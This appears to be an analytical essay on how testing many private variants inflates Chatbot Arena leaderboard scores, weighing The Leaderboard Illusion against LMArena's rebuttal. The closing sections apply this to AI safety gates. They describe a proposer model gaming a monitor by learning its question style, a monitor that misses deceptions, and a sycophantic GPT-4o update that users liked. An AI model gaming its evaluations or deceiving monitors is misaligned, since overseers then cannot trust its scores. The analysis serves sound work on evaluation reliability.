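Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model before publishing one. They collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

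Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose variants had an average score of 1,200. Publishing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the main text and an appendix.)

They also submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

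LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It rejected a claimed gain of more than 100 points, saying that the simulation behind it depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It also said that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes inflates the best score by about 11 points, and that this inflation shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A technical note making the same case, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

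The estimates from *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena of how much luck raises the best score among many variants are closer than they appear. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives an inflation of about 18 points. That formula runs slightly high, and the exact value for normal errors is 14, not far from LMArena's 11.

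The 50-point gain comes mostly from real differences between the variants. For the best of 20 variants to gain that much, their scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant has 3,000 votes, nearly all of that spread is real, and by the winner's curse formula about 47 of the 50 points come from true quality and 3 from luck.

But quality here means whatever Arena's users vote for. Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta had customised the entered version to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer. More votes would have measured that version's appeal more precisely but provided little evidence about the released model.

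Testing on the site also gives developers many of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard. The experiment still shows how a proposer that learns what kind of questions a monitor uses can improve its score without improving much elsewhere.

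Singh and colleagues asked the leaderboard's operators to publish every private score and to limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The operators have since changed some rules. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets providers list a model shortly before release if they confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. It also bars them from stopping a test of a public model once it has begun.

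Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the provider. New votes correct the winner's score more slowly if the site pools them with the old ones. With pooling, an excess of 14 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, and would take about 25,000 new votes in total to fall to 1.5.

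### Why the results differ

Luck did not distort Chatbot Arena scores much, since fourteen Arena points correspond to winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%. The distortion still mattered because the leading models were so close together. A small error can likewise decide the verdict when a gate compares a candidate with a similar incumbent.

Similarity between entries also gives less protection against inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. Kaggle and ImageNet test every model on the same cases, so two identical models get identical scores, and choosing between them cannot inflate the winning score. In Russo and Zou's terms, the choice carries no information about the errors. Arena tests variants with different users, questions and opponents, which is why identical copies ended up 17 points apart. A developer comparing similar updates should therefore test them all on the same questions, although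 any error they share would remain.

It also matters whether the number of attempts is disclosed. On Kaggle, the organisers know how many entries each team has made, and testing on the private cases corrects the winner's score. A reader of the Arena leaderboard sees one published model and doesn't know how many variants the provider tested. With that number, the reader could at least estimate how much luck had raised the model's score. For the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 13 points.

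### Without an answer key

All of these studies checked the winners by repeating the same kind of measurement on new material. Like any held-out score, this shows whether an entry won by luck, but it doesn't reveal systematic errors in the measurement. A monitor that mistakes some deceptions for honesty would do so on new questions too, so the method used for Kaggle would find no overfitting.

In the ImageNet study, accuracy fell sharply on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues could argue that selection had not caused the drop, but only because they had correct labels and dozens of models from different years. A developer whose model did worse on a new misalignment test would find it much harder to tell whether the new test was stricter or the old score was inflated.

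Kaggle participants also had good reason not to exploit the public leaderboard, because prizes depended on scores on the private cases. A proposer that only has to pass a gate has no such incentive.

Chatbot Arena has no answer key either, but users' votes define what it measures. The small group of users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before launch had also seemed to like it, and several thousand more votes of that kind might only have confirmed that preference.
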